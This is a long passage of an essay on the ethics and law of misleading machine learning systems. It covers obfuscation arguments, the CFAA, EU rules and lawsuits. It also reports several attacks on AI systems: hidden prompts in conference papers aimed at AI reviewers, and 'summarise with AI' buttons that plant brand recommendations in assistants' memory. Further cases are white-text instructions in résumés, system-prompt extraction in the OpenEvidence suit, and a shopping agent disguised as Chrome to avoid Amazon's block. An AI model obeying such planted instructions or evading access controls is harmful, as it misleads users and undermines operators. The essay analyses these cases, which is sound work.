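NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also used hidden prompts in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found one when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing the practice online. The organisers say they tell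 reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help authors whose reviewers never ask.

Auer also objects that treating reviewers as suspects destroys the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test, says that researchers gave it "overwhelming support", but he has an interest in its success, and neither man offers a survey. A person might well write the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS, such as "The claims of the paper", so on their own they would be much weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs. Outsiders cannot judge the error rate of NeurIPS's method because NeurIPS declined to explain it in detail.

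### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies hide instructions to AI assistants from their own customers. Microsoft (2026) reported in February on websites with buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, the instruction can affect its answers in later conversations on other topics.

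Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons is promoted as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

Separating instructions from documents more strictly would not stop this, because the text arrives through the link as the user's own message, not in the page that the assistant reads. An assistant that obeyed only its user would still follow it. A visitor can see the full address by hovering over the button, but few people examine a link that offers a summary.

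Microsoft reports attempts but not how many assistants changed their recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its accounts of a bankrupt business and a child exposed to unsafe content are hypothetical. Microsoft sells an assistant and security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

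Even so, this case is harder to defend than the authors' requests for praise. A company may call itself trustworthy on its own website, where readers can discount the claim, but here it stores the claim as though the customer had made it. The customer has broken no rule, yet she later gets advice that may be biased.

### Traps for scrapers

Website owners can also hide material from people to affect a machine. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, not to visit certain pages. Some crawlers that collect AI training data ignore the request. In early 2025 a pseudonymous programmer released Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages that link only to one another. That March the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which uses links that human visitors can't see to lead unwelcome crawlers into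 machine-written pages.

These traps usually contain no instructions for a language model. They work because a crawler follows links automatically and wastes time and computing power on pages nobody wants, so they are more like a fence than a false statement to someone making a decision. The owner sets them up on their own site, and a crawler that obeys robots.txt can avoid any trap the file lists.

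Nepenthes can trap crawlers in pages of nonsense intended to spoil the models that train on them, whereas Cloudflare said its own trap used real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. Nonsense that reaches a model could affect people who never visited the site, just as Nightshade could affect a teacher who wants a picture of a dog. The creator of Nepenthes warned that it could not tell search engines' crawlers from those collecting training data, so a site using it would probably disappear from search results.

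Hidden text can also fall between these cases. Suppose an applicant adds a line of white text to her résumé asking any language model to leave it unscored and pass it to a person. She doesn't claim skills she lacks or ask for praise. By NIST's classification she has still interfered with the availability of the screening program, and she is neither the employer who sets the rules nor the owner of the software. The line may also get her a human reader when other applicants don't have one. But she could make the same request in black type, where the recruiter would see it.

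## What reasons could make a manipulation legitimate?

Security researchers usually decide who the adversary is before they study a manipulation. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020), a white paper on government systems from the consultancy Accenture, states that the "user is the adversary". The users it describes include a citizen who submits her details to find out whether she qualifies for a benefit. It classes wearing glasses to fool a face recognition system as an attack on integrity, whatever the wearer's reasons. It lists four parties to a model: the people who supply training data, the provider, the developer and the user. Someone who just walks past a camera is none of these, and the paper mentions her only when she evades the camera.

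This assumption helps engineers to find a system's weaknesses, but researchers may go on to treat the adversary as a wrongdoer.

### What researchers assumed in 2020

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) asked why people who study attacks on models so rarely build tools for the people whom models harm. They studied the impact statements that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2020, which required researchers to discuss the good and bad consequences of their work. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust", "poison" and "attack", found 154, and judged 91 of them relevant. All four of them coded the 16 papers that NeurIPS had chosen as spotlights, and two coded each of the rest, settling disagreements by discussion.

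Of these papers, 88 had an impact statement. Of those statements, 62 treated robustness, meaning resistance to attack, as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Eleven did not, and 15 were unclear. Thirty-eight assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, eight rejected this, and 42 took no position. Only 36 named a specific use for the work, mostly in self-driving cars or healthcare, where hardly anyone wants a model to fail. The same statement would have been harder to write about cameras at a demonstration, where protesters may have good reason to want the model to fail.

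One of the exceptions pointed out that no technique for improving robustness works only in beneficial applications. A method that stops stickers from fooling a car may also help a camera recognise a protester.

Fewer than half of the 88 statements sided with defenders, but those 38 make up 83 per cent of the 46 that took a side. It is less clear what the researchers who wrote them believed, because Albert and colleagues read the statements without interviewing anyone. In 58 of the statements, researchers mainly restated their paper's conclusions, so some may have written whatever was quickest. The sample also includes work on problems such as estimating an average from corrupted data, where nobody is trying to avoid a camera or get a loan. The coders were not neutral either. They want researchers to use attacks against harmful systems, and one of them, Bogdan Kulynych, had already helped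 propose protective optimisation technologies.

### Unequal power and knowledge

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, a co-creator of TrackMeNot, wrote the fullest defence of misleading a data collector in their 2015 book *Obfuscation*. They had earlier outlined a political theory of the practice in *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*. Howe's *Surveillance Countermeasures* quotes their 2011 definition of obfuscation, which covers producing or adding "misleading, ambiguous, or false data" to confuse data gatherers or make their collections less reliable and valuable.

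Their argument starts from two inequalities, one of power and one of knowledge. Organisations that collect data set the terms, and they can refuse people credit, work or housing based on what they find. A person rarely knows what an organisation holds about her, who will buy it, or what future methods will reveal in it. Sometimes even the organisation cannot explain why its model singled her out.

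Brunton and Nissenbaum argue in *The Fantasy of Opting Out* that opting out of tracking is not a real choice. They follow an ordinary city resident who is on camera as soon as she leaves her flat, in the hallway, in the lift and at the cash machine. To avoid most tracking, she would have to give up her phone, her bank card and many kinds of job.

Brunton and Nissenbaum also borrow an idea from the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how poor villagers in Malaysia resisted landowners. The villagers could not risk open revolt, so they worked slowly, pretended not to understand orders and pilfered. Scott called these methods weapons of the weak. Brunton and Nissenbaum think obfuscation can play a similar part for people who can't rewrite a company's terms or use strong encryption. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, they would use it when people cannot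 opt out, the other side has more information and power, nobody knows what it will do with the data, and there is neither trust nor adequate protection.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom gives people a further reason to alter their own data. He holds that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. A detailed profile could therefore reduce a person's freedom before anyone misuses the profile.

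*Hiding in Plain Sight*, Neil Chilson's 2018 review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book in Issues in Science and Technology, doubts that obfuscation particularly suits the weak. Chilson argues that most people are already obscure, whereas a celebrity has much more to lose from a camera in a lift. Powerful organisations also use obfuscation. In 2011 allies of the Russian government used automated Twitter accounts to drown out protesters' messages. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that the powerful need obfuscation less because they have stronger tools, such as lawyers, secrecy and force. That may be true, but a justification based on weakness depends on who is using the technique. A government that floods a protest with noise cannot claim that justification, even if its software works just like TrackMeNot.

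Chilson also thinks the argument is much stronger against governments than against companies, and remarks that "Targeted advertising is not targeted killing." The distinction is fair for a company that recommends films but less convincing for one that decides who gets a mortgage.

### Four charges against obfuscation

After a lecture on TrackMeNot, a woman in the audience said that praise for deceit deeply troubled her. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that obfuscation usually involves dishonesty. Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and on that view TrackMeNot's decoy searches are wrong too. Brunton and Nissenbaum side with the many people who would excuse a lie that prevents serious harm. They therefore argue that obfuscation needs a legitimate aim to be justified, but that such an aim is not enough.

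Chilson wishes for a discussion of whether all obfuscation is lying, since a false signal seems different from a genuine but misleading one. Two shoppers who swap loyalty cards, for example, create a true record of purchases under the wrong names. It may matter more whether anyone is entitled to treat the signal as a statement. In 2012 the developer Kevin Ludlow added hundreds of invented events to his Facebook page, including two bouts of cancer and service in several foreign armies. He didn't expect anyone to believe it all, and was targeting the software that chose his advertisements. A lender who asks for an applicant's income, by contrast, expects her to vouch for the figure. The charge of dishonesty is therefore much more serious for a false loan form than for a decoy search.

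Critics also accuse TrackMeNot of wasting bandwidth and search engines' computing power. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that people disagree about what counts as waste. They point out that nobody complains that a search for "fantasy football" wastes Google's servers, and they suspect that the real objection to decoy searches is that Google doesn't want them. They accept that a user may add enough noise to spoil a profile, but think she would need very strong reasons to add so much that the search engine stops working.

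Chilson answers that the owner of a resource normally decides what counts as wasting it. He is right as a general rule, but a company that invites the public to search for anything, free of charge, has already given its users a lot of freedom. This objection to Chilson is weaker for AdNauseam, because advertisers may have to pay for the clicks it makes automatically.

The charge of free riding is harder to answer. Someone who obfuscates uses a free service but withholds the accurate data that help fund it. Brunton and Nissenbaum see nothing wrong with this if the tool is freely available to others and people who don't use it are left no worse off. They add that the company may be free riding on personal information, since it set the terms of the exchange without consulting anyone.

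Chilson objects that they have skipped the usual question about free riders, which is what would happen if everyone did the same. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a search engine costs £8 a year per user to run and earns £10 from each user it can profile. If it earns nothing from users who send decoys, it will lose money once more than a fifth of its users do so. If it can still earn £6 from each of them through advertisements matched to the search rather than the person, it will lose money only once more than half send decoys. If it could earn £8 from each, everybody could use the tool and the service would continue. Chilson's objection is therefore strong only if the company earns much more from profiles than it could from ordinary advertising.

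The last charge is that obfuscation pollutes shared data. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that the accuracy of a dataset, unlike the cleanness of water, matters only as much as the dataset's purpose. If doctors rely on a health database, people who add noise to it must justify doing so. Even then, Brunton and Nissenbaum want to know how much of a burden the database places on each person and who benefits. Chilson finds this discussion more measured but warns that people can harm themselves by spoiling data. If an entire ethnic group obfuscated its census forms, it might lose out on policies based on the census.

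Their reply assumes that people know which dataset they are polluting. Someone who sends decoys to one search engine roughly does, but an artist who posts a poisoned picture cannot know who will collect it. It could end up in a university's dataset as easily as a company's.

Brunton and Nissenbaum concede that ethics alone will not settle many of these disputes, so they turn to John Rawls's political philosophy. In his theory, a just society first protects everyone's basic rights, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome, a rule known as maximin. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that people with little power over their data are among the worst off, so a just society should leave them free to obfuscate.

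Chilson calls this analysis skeletal, because Rawls's theory can support many different systems of property rights. It can also be hard to tell who is worst off. A poor applicant who hides text in his résumé may take an interview from someone even poorer who didn't know the trick. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the Yale Law Journal, recognises the appeal of obfuscation but says it can offer at most a "second-best kind of privacy". It argues that the best kind comes from rules and design that make the use of personal data safe. Nissenbaum has since returned to the choices behind TrackMeNot and AdNauseam in *Ethical Obfuscation*, a talk at NeurIPS, and accepts that other designs might have been more effective.

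### Seven possible tests

The cases so far suggest seven reasons that could make a manipulation legitimate, but none of them is enough by itself.

Ownership of the data explains why painting one's own face seems so different from defacing a road sign, but it doesn't justify every change. An applicant who gives a bank a false income is writing about herself on her own form, but she isn't entitled to invent the figure, because the bank will act on it. Ownership can also protect people too little, because a company can recognise Alice just as well from a photograph of her that belongs to a friend as from one of her own.

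A pedestrian might say instead, "I never agreed to be judged." Few motorists have personally agreed to speed cameras either, but they may not disguise their number plates. Public rules would not work if people could reject them because they never agreed to them. Consent can also be less meaningful than it looks. A borrower may agree to a credit check only because every lender demands one, and she may not know that the model uses the time of day she applies.

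Some people draw the line at false statements and allow concealment. Thomas Aquinas similarly condemned lies but permitted prudent dissimulation. A protester's face paint passes this test, but so does a shoplifter's, since she says nothing false to anyone. The test also rules out some of the examples that Kulynych and colleagues list as possible protective technologies, such as doctors changing the codes on insurance claims to get higher payments and people faking the location of a fitness tracker to get insurance benefits. Both involve giving an insurer false information, so if either is ever justified, it must be for another reason.

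A manipulation can seem illegitimate even when it harms nobody else. For example, a borrower who will certainly repay, but whom the model has underrated, might overstate her income to get a loan. She pays every instalment, and the bank makes a profit. But she lied to get the money, and the bank never had the chance to decide on the true figures. Many people also think that some harm to others is acceptable. When Uber drivers switch off their apps together to raise fares, passengers pay more, as they might after a successful strike.

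If a system is unjust, the people it judges may owe it less. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a face recognition system could work equally well for every skin colour and still harm everyone by taking away their privacy. Improving its accuracy would not help people who object to its purpose. However, an injustice to one person does not entitle everyone else to manipulate the system. A fraud ring that exploits a bank's unfair model, for example, is not a victim of that unfairness. Almost anyone who receives an unfavourable decision can also convince themselves that the model is unjust.

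A manipulation might also be legitimate because no better remedy exists. Smart describes several alternatives to obfuscation, including blocking trackers, leaving a platform, and data strikes, in which people jointly withhold their data to pressure a company. Researchers can also audit a system, and governments can ban it. In June 2020, pressure from researchers, protesters and their own staff led several large companies to stop selling face recognition technology. These remedies have limits too, since an audit can make a harmful practice seem normal, and a ban next year will not protect people from face recognition at a march today. But the lack of another remedy does not justify every manipulation. For example, a resident who has failed to persuade the council to ban driverless cars still may not alter a stop sign.

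Chilson's question about free riders suggests a final test of whether the act would be acceptable if everyone did it. The test works well for self-promotional text in résumés, which lost its advantage in Baxi and colleagues' experiments once the practice was widespread. It works less well for leaving a social network, which would close if everyone left, even though nobody has a duty to stay. Chilson could reply that people who leave also give up the service, whereas a free rider keeps it. The result also depends on how we describe the act. Lending could not continue if everyone lied about their income. It might survive if only people whom a model had wrongly refused lied, but too many applicants would believe they were in that group.

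### Eight cases

The table applies these tests to eight cases. "Yes" means the person can reasonably give this reason, and "depends" means the answer depends on disputed facts or values. In the protest case, the protest is peaceful and the police are recording who attends. In the stop sign case, the founder of a driverless-car company alters the sign to damage a competitor.

| Case | The data are mine | I never agreed to be judged | I say nothing false | Nobody else is harmed | The system is unjust | No better remedy exists | Fine if everyone did it |
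|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face paint at a protest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Face paint while shoplifting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | No | No |
| Altered stop sign | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Decoy ad clicks | Depends | Depends | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Cloaked portrait | Yes | Yes | Depends | Usually | Depends | Depends | Yes |
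| Poisoned artwork | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| False income on a loan form | Yes | No | No | No | Depends | No | No |
| Hidden praise in a résumé | Yes | Depends | No | No | Depends | No | No |

The altered stop sign fails all seven tests. The founder doesn't own the sign, nobody was judging him, and he endangers people to gain an advantage. The false income is almost as clear a case, since the applicant can say with confidence only that the form is hers. The same goes for hidden praise in a résumé, although that applicant may not have known that software would judge her.

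Neither the protester nor the person who cloaks her portrait clearly fails any of the tests. In both cases the system might name a stranger instead, which is why the table has "usually" under harm. People may also disagree about whether a cloak counts as a false statement, since it misleads a model but not a human viewer.

The tests of ownership, agreement and false statements have the same results for the protester and the shoplifter, so anyone who relied on them alone would have to treat the two alike. They differ because the shoplifter is using the paint to steal goods, which the shop has a right to keep even if it has no right to scan its customers' faces.

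Judgments about the decoy clicks and the poisoned artwork depend much more on which test people choose. Someone who cares most about consent will sympathise with the artist, because the developer took her picture without asking, while someone who cares most about bystanders will worry about the image generator's other users. For the clicks, the user's aim also matters. If she only wants privacy, she can block trackers without running up an advertiser's bill, but that may do very little to make profiling unprofitable.

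Counting the answers in favour does not settle these cases. The shoplifter has three and the artist only two, but few people would say that stealing from a shop is easier to defend than poisoning one's own pictures. Asking whether the system is unjust does not settle them either, because the answer is "depends" in every row except the stop sign. Somebody has to judge the particular system first, and knowing how the manipulation works does not help with that.

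The two tests that best separate the cases are whether the person makes a false statement to someone entitled to the truth and whether her actions harm bystanders. The protester does well on both. AdNauseam and Nightshade harm people who may have had no part in the original wrong, so their users need a strong argument that the system is unjust and that gentler methods have failed. The applicant who asks in white type for a human reader passes the first test but does less well on the second, because the recruiter may have less time for other applicants.

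### What operators are entitled to

An operator often has good reasons to insist on accurate data, including some that concern other people's interests. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues give the example of agencies that provide subsidised health insurance, affordable housing, and loans for students or farmers. If such a programme has a fixed budget, money it pays on a false claim cannot go to an honest applicant. Even if the agency is large and powerful, the lie may therefore harm someone weaker than the person who told it.

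Safety also bears on whether a manipulation is legitimate. The same paper describes an agency that uses cameras instead of patrols to keep people out of a wildlife reserve or a hazardous area. A visitor who carries a printed patch that hides her from the detector might only want privacy. But if she has an accident, nobody will know she went in, and if she is a poacher, the animals lose their protection.

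Other users also rely on accurate results from the model. If an operator makes face recognition stricter because impostors have disguised themselves, the change may lock someone out of her own office.

An operator also cannot see motives. A bank that finds a false income on a form cannot tell whether the applicant is a fraudster or a good borrower whom the model underrated, so it has reason to object to the lie in either case. This entitles the bank to honest answers to questions it may fairly ask, but it does not entitle every operator to whatever information its system can extract from people.

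An example in the white paper shows how hard it can be to separate these interests. A government agency uses census and economic data to predict where housing will grow, and publishes the predictions to help officials, charities, businesses and the public make decisions. In a small community, a dishonest estate agent could combine the predictions with other records to identify particular houses. A resident who gave deliberately vague answers would make her home harder for the agent to identify, but would also make the predictions less reliable for her neighbours.

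## Does the law treat misleading a model as hacking?

Whether a manipulation is legal is a separate question from whether it is justified. Hacking laws date from a time when attacking a computer usually meant breaking into it, and a woman who paints her face to mislead a facial recognition system has not broken into a computer. But much of the laws' wording is broad enough that a prosecutor or a company could try to use it against her, and courts have decided very few cases that show whether they would succeed.

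### Two offences in one statute

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Section 1030(a)(2) makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) makes it an offence to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorisation. Both provisions apply to practically any computer connected to the internet. Calo and colleagues note that sentences can reach 20 years for repeat offenders and for people who threaten life. Companies can also sue under the CFAA, usually by showing that they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

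The access offence is hard to apply to someone who walks past a camera, because she gets no information from the computer behind it. A loan applicant does get a decision, but the bank invited her to fill in its form.

The damage offence is a greater risk to both of them, because the statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. If integrity includes giving correct outputs, as it does in NIST's definition of an integrity violation, then make-up that causes a camera to misidentify someone has arguably damaged the system. The make-up does no damage if integrity covers only files and programs.

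### The sign and the face under the CFAA

Calo and colleagues considered how the damage offence would apply to the founder who defaces a stop sign and the shoplifter who wears make-up, and found a plausible case on each side. A prosecutor could say that the founder transmitted information from the sign to a rival's car and so caused a crash. If he had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply. Courts have also interpreted "transmission" broadly when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court applied the statute to a man who had used a radio signal to jam a city's police dispatch system.

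The founder's lawyer could answer that the founder did not bypass any security measure, and that changing what a camera sees is very different from sending malicious code. The most useful precedent for this side is *United States v. Kane*, an unpublished 2015 decision. The defendant had discovered that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to hold him liable because he had not circumvented anything. Calo and colleagues compare him to the teenagers who rated skateboarding as risk-averse, who could also say that they played by the rules they were given.

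Calo and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to the shoplifter's face as to the founder's sign, whichever side is right about the sign, because she also shows a camera something intended to mislead it. They think her right to alter her face, which the founder lacked with the sign, makes little difference under the CFAA. Physical harm doesn't reliably separate the cases either, since a misled car will not always crash, and the statute doesn't require harm if the computer belongs to the government and helps to provide security. A ruling against the founder could therefore make it a crime to wear make-up at an airport to avoid recognition by the security agency's cameras. The CFAA also punishes attempts, and it is unclear whether someone who wears such make-up all day is attempting an offence against every camera she passes.

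This argument is strong on the statute's wording, but judges might not follow it. They could treat the cases differently by deciding that only the founder acted "without authorization", or that a missed face is not damage. No court appears to have ruled on either case.

Calo and colleagues also worried that a broad reading of the CFAA would discourage researchers from testing models, because the law has no exemption for research. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. That policy reduces the risk of prosecution, but a company can still sue researchers.

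Under a narrow reading, though, firms might have too little reason to make their models hard to trick. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, pursues companies with poor security for unfair or deceptive practices, and its cases have generally involved break-ins. Calo and colleagues argue that a firm that fails to anticipate and address tricking acts as irresponsibly, or as "unfairly", as one that neglects security in general. They acknowledge that this is in tension with their warning against treating tricking as hacking, so they propose that the FTC treat poor resistance to known tricking techniques as a separate category of unfairness.

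The FTC Act's unfairness test might also distinguish altered stop signs from make-up that defeats face recognition better than hacking law does. Under the Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A car that drives through altered stop signs can injure its passengers. A camera's failure to recognise someone in make-up may be a problem for its operator, but it is hard to see which consumer it injures.

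### Which manipulations carry a risk?

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines a simpler case, in which a customer pays to send queries to an image recognition service. The terms, modelled on Google's, forbid reverse engineering, scraping and disrupting the service.

They think a customer who alters an image to get the answer she wants is unlikely to be liable under either offence. She is allowed to send queries, and she does not bypass a technical barrier or break the service's terms, so she has not exceeded her access. She has not caused damage either. Courts have looked for physical destruction, corrupted or deleted files, or data that have become less complete or usable, but the service has only given a wrong answer.

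On this reading, the CFAA's damage offence protects something close to artefact integrity, which concerns the files rather than the correctness of the outputs. An operator's best reply is that the statute also protects "information". If a camera writes the wrong name in a shop's visitor log because of something the visitor did on purpose, the log contains false information. But the same argument would treat anyone who gives a website a false date of birth as a hacker, and courts have reason to avoid reading a criminal statute that way.

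The conclusion about evasion covers only the act of misleading the model. In one example, researchers added harmless code from an online games repository to ransomware, and an antivirus program then accepted it as safe. Someone who used that ransomware to lock a company's files would still commit the damage offence.

Copying a model carries more legal risk than misleading it. Researchers have copied commercial models for less than $3 by querying them and training their own models on the answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought a court might find a violation if it interpreted the access offence broadly and the terms of service prohibited building a database from the answers. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier paper by Siva Kumar and others, covered copyright and tort law as well as computer crime, and also found some kinds of manipulation more likely to lead to liability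 than others.

Poisoning fits the damage offence better than evasion does, because it changes the trained model, which a company could describe as corrupting its program. The prosecution would still have to prove the other elements. An artist who posts an altered picture on her own website doesn't send it to the developer, whose crawler copies it, so it is debatable whether she has transmitted it to the developer's computer. She must also have intended to cause damage. A Glaze user can say that she only wanted to stop models from imitating her style, but that is harder for someone who uses Nightshade, a tool designed to make the model worse. Calo et al. and Siva Kumar et al. wrote before either tool existed, and no court appears to have decided whether poisoning one's own published work violates the CFAA.

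Hiding instructions in a résumé closely fits part of the offence, because the applicant knowingly transmits text that works as a "command" to the employer's computer. But if the only effect is that the model ranks him higher than it should, the employer would again have difficulty showing damage.

### What Van Buren changed

When Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote their paper, US appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. Four held that a person could do so by using permitted access for an improper purpose, such as one that a company's policy forbade. Three required something more, such as bypassing a technical barrier.

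In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court chose the narrower approach, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or folders.

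This helps people who give a model misleading input through a channel they are allowed to use. A loan applicant who is permitted to submit a form does not exceed her access just because she wants to raise her score without becoming a safer borrower. She may still be doing something else wrong, such as lying to the bank.

The court left open whether the limits on access must be technical or can also come from a contract or policy. A service could still argue that its terms put part of its system off limits. The court also did not decide what counts as damage under section 1030(a)(5)(A). It remarked that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files, which supports the view that a wrong answer is not damage. But it made this remark in a case about access, so the argument over the stop sign remains unresolved.

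### Laws that mention input

Calo and colleagues cite the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, as an example of a law that makes roughly the same assumptions as the CFAA, because it includes an offence of illegal access. However, other parts of the Convention apply to people who put data into a computer without breaking into it:

- Article 5 covers seriously hindering a computer system by inputting data, among other methods.
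- Article 7 covers inputting data to produce inauthentic data that someone is meant to act on as authentic for legal purposes.
- Article 8 covers dishonestly causing another person to lose property by "any input" of data, in order to gain an economic benefit without right.

The fraud ring that submits forged payslips to a bank could fall under both Article 7 (forgery) and Article 8 (fraud). An applicant who lies about her income under her own name is less likely to be committing forgery, because countries need only cover deception about who issued the data, according to the Convention's explanatory report. She might still be committing fraud if the bank loses money. A protester who paints her face takes nobody's property, and one unrecognised face is unlikely to seriously hinder a camera network.

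The Convention requires its members to pass criminal laws. Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, does the same within the European Union. It covers seriously hindering or interrupting a system by inputting data "without right", but has no equivalent of the Convention's fraud offence. An act is "without right" if the system's owner or another holder of rights in it has not authorised the act, or if national law does not permit it. The person whose data go into the system cannot authorise the act herself unless national law lets her. If a camera's operator forbids face paint, a prosecutor would still have to prove that wearing it seriously hindered or interrupted the system, and member states may exempt minor cases.

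The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closest to covering a misleading input. Section 3 applies to someone who does an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer", knows it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data or is reckless about doing so. It does not require serious hindrance. Someone who makes a camera record the wrong name might be impairing the reliability of its data. An act is unauthorised unless the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide on such acts, or has consent from someone who is.

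*DPP v Lennon* (2006), an English case decided under an earlier version of section 3, shows how courts might interpret that consent. A former employee had sent a company about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a computer that receives email normally consents to receiving messages, but not to a flood of them meant to disrupt the computer. By the same reasoning, an employer that asks for résumés consents to receiving them, but perhaps not to a line written to take over its screening program. This reasoning would be harder to extend to someone who walks past a camera wearing make-up, since it is unclear whether wearing make-up is an act in relation to a computer. No British court appears to have ruled on either situation.

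### Who is an unauthorised third party?

The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that make and use models rather than the people who might mislead those models. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk systems include those that score people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or identify people remotely by their faces. Where appropriate, providers of these systems must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err.

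It is not obvious whether a woman who alters her own input is an unauthorised third party. Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions, doesn't define "unauthorised" or "third party". One possible reading is that everyone except the provider and the operator is a third party, and that she is unauthorised because neither of them allowed her to change the output.

There are good arguments against this reading. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines "third party" to exclude the data subject, and the AI Act borrows several definitions from that regulation, though not this one. Recital 76, part of the Act's introductory text, attributes the same danger to "malicious third parties", which suggests that lawmakers were not thinking of a pedestrian who wants privacy. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

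The reference to vulnerabilities narrows the duty further, because an applicant who permanently pays off a debt changes the model's output without exploiting any weakness in it. The Act's phrase about inputs that make a model err also seems to exclude an applicant who was wrongly refused by the model and changes her form to get the right answer. That reading is close to the error-region definition of an attack.

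Article 15 places the duty on the provider, so it does not forbid her to do anything, even if she is an unauthorised third party. But if that term covers her, a company that sells face recognition has a legal reason to make its system recognise her despite her make-up, and a bank's supplier may think it has to prevent an honest applicant's adjustments.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are developing technical standards to support the Act. No published standard or official guidance appears to specify whether data subjects are third parties under Article 15(5). A cybersecurity standard is also unlikely to settle what people may do with their own faces, since its purpose is to help providers protect their systems.

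No court has ruled on the phrase, and it may be some time before one does. According to The National Law Review, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

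### A prompt injection case that settled

OpenEvidence makes an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that someone from Pathway had posed as a medical professional to use the tool, then typed prompts designed to make the tool reveal its system prompt, which OpenEvidence considered a trade secret. The suit included a claim under the CFAA.

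The dispute grew to include Doximity, which runs a network for doctors and bought Pathway later that year. *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reported that on 15 October 2026 OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge they had agreed in principle to settle. Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) confirmed that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled the dispute, which included accusations of corporate espionage and of impersonating doctors. The settlement ended the dispute without a trial, while the companies were still arguing over evidence.

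A judgment might have decided whether an instruction telling a model to keep something secret counts as a barrier to access. That question is difficult after *Van Buren* because such an instruction is only text that the model usually follows. But the court could have avoided it, because OpenEvidence had a much more conventional argument about access if someone used a false identity to get past a check meant to admit only doctors.

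The case would have been only a rough guide to how the law treats hidden text in a résumé, because an applicant who hides a line does not log in to the employer's system or extract anything from it. The employer itself gives the résumé to the model.

### A shopping agent that would not identify itself

The leading US case involves a different kind of disguise, one that allegedly hid an AI shopping assistant's identity from Amazon. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon says Perplexity made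 the assistant look like an ordinary Chrome browser, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the appeals court in that case let a platform withdraw a third party's access even though users had shared their passwords with it, and treated any access after a formal warning as unauthorised. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the protected areas of Amazon's store, but temporary stays kept the order from taking effect while Perplexity appealed (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

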